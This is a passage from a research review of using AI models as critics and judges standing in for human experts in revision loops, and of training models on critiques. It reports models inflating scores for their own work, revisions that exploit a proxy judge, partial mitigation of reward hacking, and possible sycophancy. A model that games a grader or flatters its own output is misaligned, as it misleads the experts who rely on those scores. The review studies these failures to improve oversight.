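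Most of that rise was not just one grader's inflation, because graders other than the writer gave the final projects 73% on average, compared with 65% for projects that the writers had revised twice without feedback. But all these graders were models, which may share blind spots. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, only made-up data lowered the marks substantially. The assignment also asked for a statement on the use of AI, and 64 of the 147 final projects credited a company that hadn't made the model that wrote them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash credited Anthropic in all 21 of its projects. A grader without information about which model wrote a project can't catch this error, however many rounds it gets.

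On average, models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other graders did. The gap was 37 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Opus 5.5 scored itself 7 points lower than the others did, and GPT-6 Sol scored itself 3 points lower. These differences partly reflect how leniently each model grades in general. They are consistent with the older finding that stronger models inflate their own scores less. But the projects went through two revisions and no people rated the results, so the figures can't show whether quality would fall over a longer loop.

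Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, did find a fall. They used IFEval, a set of requests with requirements that a program can check, and gave the refiner feedback from a judge that saw only the response ("blind") or also the instructions ("informed"). These are the percentages of requirements met, on 300 responses:

| Feedback | Start | After one round | After three rounds |
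|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 85.1 | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| Informed judge | 85.1 | 89.9 | 92.6 |
| None, only a request to revise | 85.1 | 91.0 | 89.9 |

In a single round on a larger set, the blind judge's comments led to about as many repairs as a bare request to revise (90 against 98) but about six times as many breakages (331 against 56). The judge had wrongly criticized 185 of the 331, and the other 146 broke during edits aimed at something else. A judge that saw the user's request without its specific requirements did nearly as much damage. A proxy is usually in that position, with access to the task but not to the expert's criteria. A program did the scoring, so the fall in quality is certain whether or not the judge's own assessment of the text was rising.

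### Separate contexts

The essay study suggests a simple precaution: scoring drafts in a conversation that doesn't contain the earlier rounds. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested a related idea for finding errors. A model reviewed its own work either in the session that produced it or in a new session that contained only the finished text. Reviewing twice in the same session was not measurably better than reviewing once, but reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing twice in the same one. The comparison is imperfect because the two conditions also differed in the language of the review.

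A new session removes only the influence of the conversation. Several of Alexander's graders overrated their own work even though they saw no earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues used a blind judge that started afresh each round, and the text still got worse.

Clearing the refiner's history as well would be a mistake on many tasks. Yen and colleagues found that replacing earlier attempts with a summary lowered success on medical conversations and research reports. It seems better to keep the refiner's history and add a judge that has none. Such a judge only detects inflated scores, though. In the essay study, its scores stayed close to the human scores while the essays kept getting worse.

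### A different model, or several critics

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared self-review with review by a model from another family. Self-review found more errors, but only because it rejected so many answers, including 35% of the correct ones. Rejections led to repairs 15% of the time under self-review and 43% of the time with the outside reviewer. Only the outside reviewer raised accuracy significantly.

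Self-review did little damage in that experiment because the refiner mostly did not act on it. Of 18 correct answers that self-review rejected, the refiner made three worse and returned the other 15 unchanged. With the same critic, a refiner that incorporated critiques more faithfully would have done more damage, so better incorporation increases the harm a bad proxy can do.

The second model must also be capable enough and have the right information. In Alexander's experiment, weaker graders generally did not improve stronger writers, and Opus 5.5 reached 93% without feedback and 94% with it. Kumar and colleagues repeated their test with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, and its feedback also did harm when it couldn't see the requirements.

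Using several critics can average out errors that are peculiar to one of them. If $k$ critics have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.6 between critics, averaging four of them brings the variance down to 70% of one critic's, and adding more cannot bring it below 60%. If all of them overrate ornate prose by a point, the average does too.

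In *N-CRITICS*, Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) had several open models criticise a text in up to four rounds of revision. Average toxicity fell from 0.213 to 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, and using more than four critics brought no further improvement. Revision stopped once measured toxicity was below 10%, so the final figure partly reflects the stopping rule. On factual questions, comments from small critic models did not help and sometimes made answers worse. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws shared by the critics could carry over into the text.

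Requiring critics to agree didn't help in Kumar and colleagues' loop. When the refiner acted only on faults that two versions of the informed judge both reported, it met 89.3% of the requirements after three rounds, slightly less than with no feedback. Letting critics talk to each other is risky, since *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* cites evidence that debate between model judges can amplify their biases. Ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that *HARVE* (2026) cites. The same is probably true of groups of critics.

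### Stopping early

Human ratings of most aspects of GPT-3.5's essays stopped improving after one round. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision added 13 points and the second added 5, but half of the score changes in the second were no larger than the differences when a grader rescored the same project. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) describes a loop that kept every revision. The texts grew longer, and the ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Adding a judge to reject worse revisions improved the results, though this method depends on the judge's accuracy.

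One or two rounds is therefore a sensible default when nothing outside the proxy can confirm further gains. That limit doesn't fix a loop whose critic lacks the criteria, because most of the quality loss from the blind judge's feedback came in the first round. Acting only on that judge's most severe complaint cut that loss by about 60%, but the responses still ended up worse than they began.

The proxy's own scores can't show when to stop revising. In *Vibe Patenting*, the model judge's score for patent drafts was still rising in the fourth round of revisions based on its reports. The score would rise whether the drafts were improving or the revisions were exploiting the proxy. To tell which is happening, somebody has to judge the drafts as the expert would.

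### Sandwiching

Experts can contribute without taking part in the loop. Ajeya Cotra's *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021) proposed an arrangement now called sandwiching, for tasks on which the model is more capable than the non-experts using it but less reliable than experts. The non-experts work with the model and try to reach the experts' standard, and the experts only check the result.

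For the deposit letters, a paralegal might work with the model for as many rounds as she likes. A lawyer then reads a sample of letters without knowing whether each came from the paralegal, the model alone or another lawyer. If he or she judges the paralegal's letters to be as good as the other lawyer's, the firm has some reason to use the procedure when no lawyer is free. If not, the firm changes the procedure and tests it on new letters.

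In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version of this test. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and answer keys replaced the experts. People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. The result is encouraging, but the model is old and a multiple-choice question has one right answer. Writing usually has no answer key, so an expert must do the checking, and she checks the whole procedure. A paralegal who trusts the model too much would fail the test, just as a poor proxy would.

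### Correcting the proxy's average with a few expert ratings

When a proxy has scored a thousand outputs, an expert can't rescore them all, but she can measure how far the proxy is off. The method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. Let $p_i$ be the proxy's scores on $N$ outputs. On a separate random sample of $n$ outputs from the same source, let $p_j$ be the proxy's scores and $h_j$ the expert's. The estimate of the expert's average over all the outputs is

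$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-p_j).$$

Suppose the proxy averages 8.2 on 1,000 outputs. On another 50, chosen at random, the proxy averages 8.1 and the expert averages 7.0. The expert scores these 1.1 points lower on average, so the estimate of the expert's average on the 1,000 outputs is $8.2-1.1=7.1$. This is slightly above 7.0 because the proxy's scores suggest that the 50 were a little weaker than the rest.

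The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small sample. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error is $1.4/\sqrt{50}=0.20$, and the 95% interval is about 6.7 to 7.5. The error in the proxy's average over 1,000 outputs is negligible. Halving the width of the interval would take 200 expert ratings.

Including the proxy's scores helps only if the differences between them and the expert's ratings vary less than the ratings themselves. If her ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8, using them alone would give a wider interval, 7.0 plus or minus 0.5. If the standard deviation were 1.2, using them alone would give a narrower interval, plus or minus 0.33, and she could ignore the proxy. When both sets of scores are equally spread out, the proxy helps if its correlation with the expert's ratings is above 0.5.

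*Vibe Patenting* shows how much a model judge's agreement with an expert can vary within one task. A patent attorney and the judge scored 22 of the same drafts from 1 to 10. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.72, but the judge's were 1.85 points higher on average. The mean absolute difference was also 1.85, so the judge almost never scored a draft lower than the attorney did. The judge's scores for disclosure were 3.41 points too high on average. Its scores for the strength of the patent claims were only 0.06 points too high, but their correlation with the attorney's was just 0.10, so the judge ranked the drafts very differently. Developers should therefore correct the judge's scores separately for each criterion.

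Applying the same correction to every round can't show whether revising helped. For the weaker of the two refiners, the judge's average rose by 1.28 points over four rounds, and subtracting 1.85 from both the first and last averages leaves that gain unchanged. If the judge's error grew during the loop, the corrected gain would still include that increase. To estimate the real gain, the attorney would have to score one random sample of first drafts and another of final drafts.

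### Why the sample comes after the last round

The correction holds only for the kind of text that the expert rated. In the worked example, suppose she had instead rated 50 first drafts, giving them an average of 5.8 where the proxy gave 6.0. Applying that difference of −0.2 to the final drafts would give an estimate of 8.0 instead of 7.1. Her ratings would be accurate for the first drafts, but the proxy is more likely to overrate the final drafts that the loop produced.

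In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) analyses a related problem in conversations, where a model's answers influence what users ask next. One model can outperform another on a fixed set of prompts but do worse when each is tested on the prompts it leads users to write. In a revision loop, the critic's comments shape the drafts it later scores, so a critic that is accurate on the starting drafts may not be accurate on the final ones.

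Ratings used to build the proxy are no use for correcting it either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 cases until the judge agreed exactly with the human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 cases, it agreed exactly on 51.9%.

The expert's sample should therefore be drawn at random from the final drafts, and should not have been used in the proxy's prompt or in any critique. If she dislikes what she finds and the developer runs another round, she needs a new sample from the new drafts. She may have to repeat the check after each further round, but 50 ratings are still far less work than a critique of every draft in every round.

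## Training models on critiques

After the lawyer has the refiner remove a threat to sue from one letter, the first draft of the next letter may still threaten to sue another landlord. Training can make such a correction last because it changes the model's parameters. Developers can train a model on critiques to improve its first drafts or to make it better at using new critiques.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

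Early experiments aimed at better first drafts. The method that Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried on Reddit summaries in 2022 became known as imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied it to summaries on a larger scale and to short programs. It has five steps:

1. The model writes an output for a task.
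2. A person writes a critique of that output.
3. A refiner sees the task, the output and the critique, and writes several revisions.
4. A selection rule picks the best revision.
5. Fine-tuning makes the original model more likely to write the chosen revision when it sees only the task.

The last step is what keeps the improvement. If $x$ is the task and $y^*$ the chosen revision, training minimises

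$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb E_x\left[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model. The draft and the critique don't appear in this formula, so the model learns to write straight away what it would otherwise have written only after feedback.

For programs, the selection rule keeps revisions that pass the tests. Summaries have no tests, so a language model reads each of five revisions and answers whether it incorporates the critique. The score is

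$$r=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})},$$

averaged over five wordings of the question. Human evaluators preferred the revision chosen this way to a random one 56% of the time. The 2022 rule, which picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment, managed 48%, no better than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had worked before because the researchers wrote those comments themselves and often described the ideal summary, whereas the new comments came from many hired annotators. Simply taking the longest revision did best, at 65%.

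For each of 5,000 summaries, the annotators criticised the most important fault and wrote a summary of their own. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on different versions of this data and had people compare the models' summaries of 698 other posts with human-written ones.

| What GPT-3 learned from | Preferred to the human summary (%) |
|---|---|
| No new training (the instruction-tuned version that wrote the drafts) | 22.5 |
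| The uncriticised drafts | 27.3 |
| Human-written summaries | 28.9 |
| Revisions chosen by ILF | 31.3 |

Training GPT-3 on drafts that nobody had criticised produced more than half of the 8.8-point gain. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so ILF's lead over training on human-written summaries could be due to chance. Generating 64 summaries and keeping the one rated highest by a model trained on people's preferences worked better than any of these methods. Combining that approach with ILF raised the win rate against human-written summaries to 50.8%, about level with the human writers.

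The programming experiment used CodeGen-Mono, an old 6-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on only 78 revisions based on human critiques, it solved 36% of test problems on one attempt, up from 26%. Chen and colleagues also had InstructGPT write both the critiques and the revisions. Training on those gave 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt, so InstructGPT's feedback didn't help and may have hurt. The comparison doesn't show whether the critiques, the revisions or both were bad, and the researchers expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

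Model feedback could already help when developers used it more selectively. In *Policy Improvement Using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong (2024) reports training a feedback model on a large language model's comments and using it to choose which of an agent's actions to imitate. One round of this raised task completion in unfamiliar environments by 3.5% to 12.0%.

### Training a refiner to use critiques

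A model can also learn to make better use of critiques in general. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a method for this called reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL2F). It turns problems with checkable answers into conversations between a refiner and a critic, which the paper calls the student and the teacher. The same model can play both roles, but only the critic sees privileged information, such as the reference solution or the output of hidden tests.

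The refiner answers first. If the answer is wrong, the critic gives guidance without revealing the solution, and the refiner tries again. The reward is 1 if the refiner solves the problem within $T_{\max}$ turns and 0 otherwise. Training therefore maximises the expected share of problems solved within $T_{\max}$ turns, which is Yen and colleagues' Seq@K with $K = T_{\max}$. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems rewards only a correct first answer, so it gives the refiner no practice in using a critique.

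If critics gave away answers, the refiner could earn the reward by copying. Klissarov and colleagues searched the critics' messages for the answer with a text match and a model judge, which flagged an average of 0.3% of cases. That rules out simple copying as the main explanation for their results, but a critic can disclose a decisive step without stating the answer. In one printed conversation about a differential equation, the critic says that the term $-2y$ should not be there, and the refiner works out why and then solves the problem. Such hints are legitimate teaching, but only a critic who knows the solution can give them so reliably.

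The researchers first trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on solutions improved its first answers as much as RL2F did, but RL2F's lead grew with every turn of feedback. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on harder mathematics. On HardMath2, a set of graduate-level problems, the trained Flash model came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro after several turns of feedback.

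Some of the skill carried over to other subjects. The table gives the percentage solved with a critic's help after training on mathematics alone:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

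The average gain is 6.9 points, but two-thirds of it comes from the language puzzles. The researchers also tested RL2F on ten multi-turn tasks without a critic, such as poker, Wordle and solving a maze. It beat the untrained model on eight, and the mean of the ten listed scores rose from 48.8 to 53.5. (The paper reports lower averages of 46.9 and 51.7, with almost the same difference.) Three tasks account for over four-fifths of that gain. On Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, the score fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

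In the printed conversations, the untrained model often repeats its wrong answer after a precise correction, much as the refiners in *Feedback Friction* did. The trained model works through the correction and changes its answer. These are selected examples, but together with the gains over several turns, they suggest that training makes the model less likely to repeat a wrong answer after a correction.

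A model trained with RL2F doesn't retain corrections from one conversation to the next, and Klissarov and colleagues leave turning them into lasting knowledge as an open problem. They also ask whether the training could encourage sycophancy, agreeing with whatever the user says, but they didn't measure it. The concern is reasonable because the critic comments only on wrong answers during training, so the refiner gets no practice in defending a correct answer against a mistaken critique.

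### Learning to predict the critic

In another version, the refiner learns to predict the critic's messages as well as answer them. The critic can see the solution, but the refiner has to predict each message from the conversation alone. After training, one model plays both roles without seeing the solution. It improved more over several turns than an agent guided by a critic that had the solution.

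This is surprising, because self-refinement usually achieves little on reasoning problems, and Xie and colleagues' critic had gained little from similar training. Klissarov and colleagues think that learning from an informed critic gives the model a better internal evaluator and keeps it from falling into the loops that biased self-feedback causes. If a checker still stopped each run at the first correct answer during testing, as it did in training, some of the gain would come from extra attempts, since the model would never have the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The problems also have definite solutions. A model that learns to predict criticism of a proof may learn something about proofs in general, but the result is no evidence that it could work out a particular lawyer's tastes.

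### Training on explanations of mistakes

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic's explanation adds anything when the critic already knows the right action. It studies agents that use tools over many steps, on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Each agent first attempted the training tasks. A critic, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step using information the agent did not have, such as the reference actions and grading criteria. When a step was wrong, the critic wrote one sentence in the agent's voice, such as "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation", followed by the correct action.

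In a training example, the agent's mistake stays in the conversation, followed by a fixed message that a coach has flagged the step. The agent learns to write the explanation and then the correct action. It also learns to repeat its correct steps, at a tenth of the weight. Leaving out the correct steps lowered one agent's score by 7.1 points, probably because most steps in a task are ordinary ones that the agent already handles well. After training there is no coach or flag, so any benefit has to appear in the agent's normal behaviour.

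The researchers compared several versions on four agents, using the same attempts and annotations for each. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| What the agent learns at a mistaken step | τ²-Bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Correct action, with the mistake deleted | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Correct action, with the mistake kept | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| Explanation only | 56.1 | 58.8 |
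| Explanation and correct action | 57.1 | 62.0 |

Leaving the mistake in made little difference by itself, but learning to explain it helped with every agent in both environments. Training on both the explanation and the action beat deleting the mistake by 8.4 points on average, or 5.6 points excluding one agent's 27.3-point gain on WebShop.

The explanation-only result is the most striking, because Zeng and colleagues say this version never trained on the correct action. But it may have, because their appendix describes the critique as the critic's whole analysis, and the prompt required that analysis to end with the correct action. If the action was left in, the comparison would show that training on an action with a reason is better than training on an action alone, which is still useful but less surprising.

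They also varied what the critic knew and how detailed its instructions were. For the three smaller agents on τ²-Bench, the average success rates were:

| Critic's instructions | With privileged information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 53.0 | 45.5 |
| Minimal | 50.3 | 44.5 |

When the critic had detailed instructions, removing its privileged information lowered scores by 7.5 points. The drop ranged from 12.4 points for the smallest Gemma agent to 2.6 for Nemotron 3 Nano. Replacing the detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered scores by only 2.7 points, so a developer with limited time would likely gain more from finding out the criteria than from polishing the critic's prompt.

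Even without privileged information, training raised success from 38.2% to 45.5%, about half of the full gain. Yen and colleagues found that critics without the rubric helped no more than fresh attempts did. The critic here may have done better because it could still read the airline's or shop's written policy, which contains most of what counts as a mistake. The lawyer's preferences about stained carpets aren't in any policy document, so a proxy for her without privileged information might lose far more of the gain.

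Gemma 4 31B also played the customer on τ²-Bench and judged some of what the agents told it, so some of the gain there could come from agents learning to deal with Gemma in particular. But that can't explain all of the benefit, because explanations helped at least as much on WebShop, which has no simulated customer and checks whether the purchase meets the request.

### Learning from users' replies

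Developers who don't want to rely on a simulated critic can use the plentiful replies that real users write after an unsatisfactory answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify user messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and included feedback. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. Only 1.25% of all messages were praise.

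Their first method resembles ILF, with a user's reply in place of an annotator's critique. A model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrites its answer in the light of the reply. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, by maximising

$$\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right)\right].$$

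Here $x$ is the conversation, $y^+$ is the rewrite, $y^-$ is the original answer, and $p$ is a summary of the user's preferences drawn from past conversations. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the model from before training, $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The objective increases as the rewrite becomes more likely relative to the original answer under the trained model than under the reference model.

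A model judge compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on behalf of 100 other users. The trained model won 52.0% of comparisons, up from 32.5% before training. It still won 46.3% when the rewrites were produced without the reply or the original answer, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what the users had said. On AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions, the reply made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%). The reply helped more with personal preferences. When each model also got a summary of the user's preferences at test time, training on the replies raised its personalisation score from 54.6% to 62.5%.

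Ten people also compared answers from the trained and untrained models, and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare the trained model with the version trained without the replies, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the replies caused the improvement. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues had Llama write new answers to go with the users' messages. This weakens the data, because a user's complaint may refer to a fault that the new answer doesn't have.

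A reward model discarded rewrites that scored below the originals, and a further filter removed low-quality examples. Without filtering, the gain on the user test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. People's replies supplied the suggestions, but a model selected which ones to train on. The team's second method relies on a model even more. It samples 64 answers to a request, and a reward model, acting as a kind of human proxy, uses the preference summary to choose the best and worst for that user. *WildReward* (2026) similarly uses a model to grade users' replies, then trains a reward model on the grades. If a reply is unclear, the grading instructions let the model judge the quality of the answer directly.

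In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs no rewrite or reward model. It compares how probable each token (a word or part of one) of the original answer is with and without the user's reply in the prompt. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ without the reply and $q_i$ with it, given the answer up to that point, the training signal is

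$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose seeing the complaint lowers the model's probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.1. The signal is then $\log(0.1/0.6)=-1.79$, and training makes the extra words less likely. If the user's next message is instead "What is 27×4?", the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

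They trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained signs of feedback, and then on a random selection of the same size. The results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, are:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
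| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, but they came from ordinary conversations without labels. With randomly chosen conversations, most of the gains shrank and performance on mathematics and code got slightly worse, which is relevant to the dispute over how noisy user feedback is. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, directly on the answers in the selected conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the improvement came from the users' reactions rather than the answers themselves.

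Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models to suit individual users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But in this experiment the same model, Qwen3-8B, both simulated the user and judged the answers. A real person with less consistent preferences might be much harder to learn from. The researchers also warn that the method doesn't distinguish a well-meaning user from one who is steering the model towards unsafe behaviour.

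### When a proxy's mistakes enter the model

In the feedback loop, the proxy that asked for the deposit letter to mention the stained carpet affects one letter at a time, and anyone who reads the conversation can find the request. If the firm fine-tunes a model on a thousand letters revised with that proxy, the model may mention stains in its first drafts, even in letters for tenants whose landlords never noticed any. No critic is running, so the conversation contains no request that would explain why the stains appear. The firm could trace the cause only by searching the old critiques, if it kept them, or by comparing the model's letters with those from before training.

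How far a mistake spreads should depend on the kind of training. Fine-tuning on revisions teaches a model roughly how often something occurs, so if 30% of the training letters mention a stain, about 30% of similar new letters probably will too. Reinforcement learning on the proxy's own score can spread the mistake further. If mentioning a stain always raises the score, training favors mentioning one in every letter, even if the proxy asked for it in only a few critiques. These are inferences from how the methods work, as none of the experiments above measured how a single mistaken preference spreads.

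Some methods have a safeguard against wrong critiques. In ILF's programming task, a revision that follows bad advice fails the tests and never becomes training data. RL2F rewards only correct answers, so the refiner gets no reward if a misleading hint leads it to a wrong one. ILF's rule for summaries offers much less protection because it scores revisions by whether they incorporate the critique, so a revision that faithfully follows a bad critique can get the highest score. Letters and reports have the same problem, because there is usually no test that would reject a bad revision.

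Some evidence suggests that training on poor feedback can make a model worse. InstructGPT's critiques and revisions left CodeGen-Mono no better than before, and possibly worse. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 4 31B also learned from its own critiques, written with privileged information. The first round of training raised its success on τ²-Bench from 65.1% to 69.4%, but a second lowered it to 65.4%. On WebShop the second round helped slightly. The drop on τ²-Bench might be due to chance, since there were 60 test tasks, and nobody traced it to particular critiques. Agents trained with feedback from critics without privileged information still beat untrained ones, so poor feedback doesn't always make a model worse.

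There is no such evidence for a proxy that stands in for one particular expert. The direct test would be to train a model on the proxy's critiques and have the expert rate first drafts written before and after the training, without knowing which is which. If the lawyer rated 50 letters of each kind and her ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the difference between the averages would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Having her rate both models' drafts of the same 50 letters would probably narrow that. A habit that spoils only one letter in thirty might still not show up in the averages, so she would also have to write down what bothered her in each letter.
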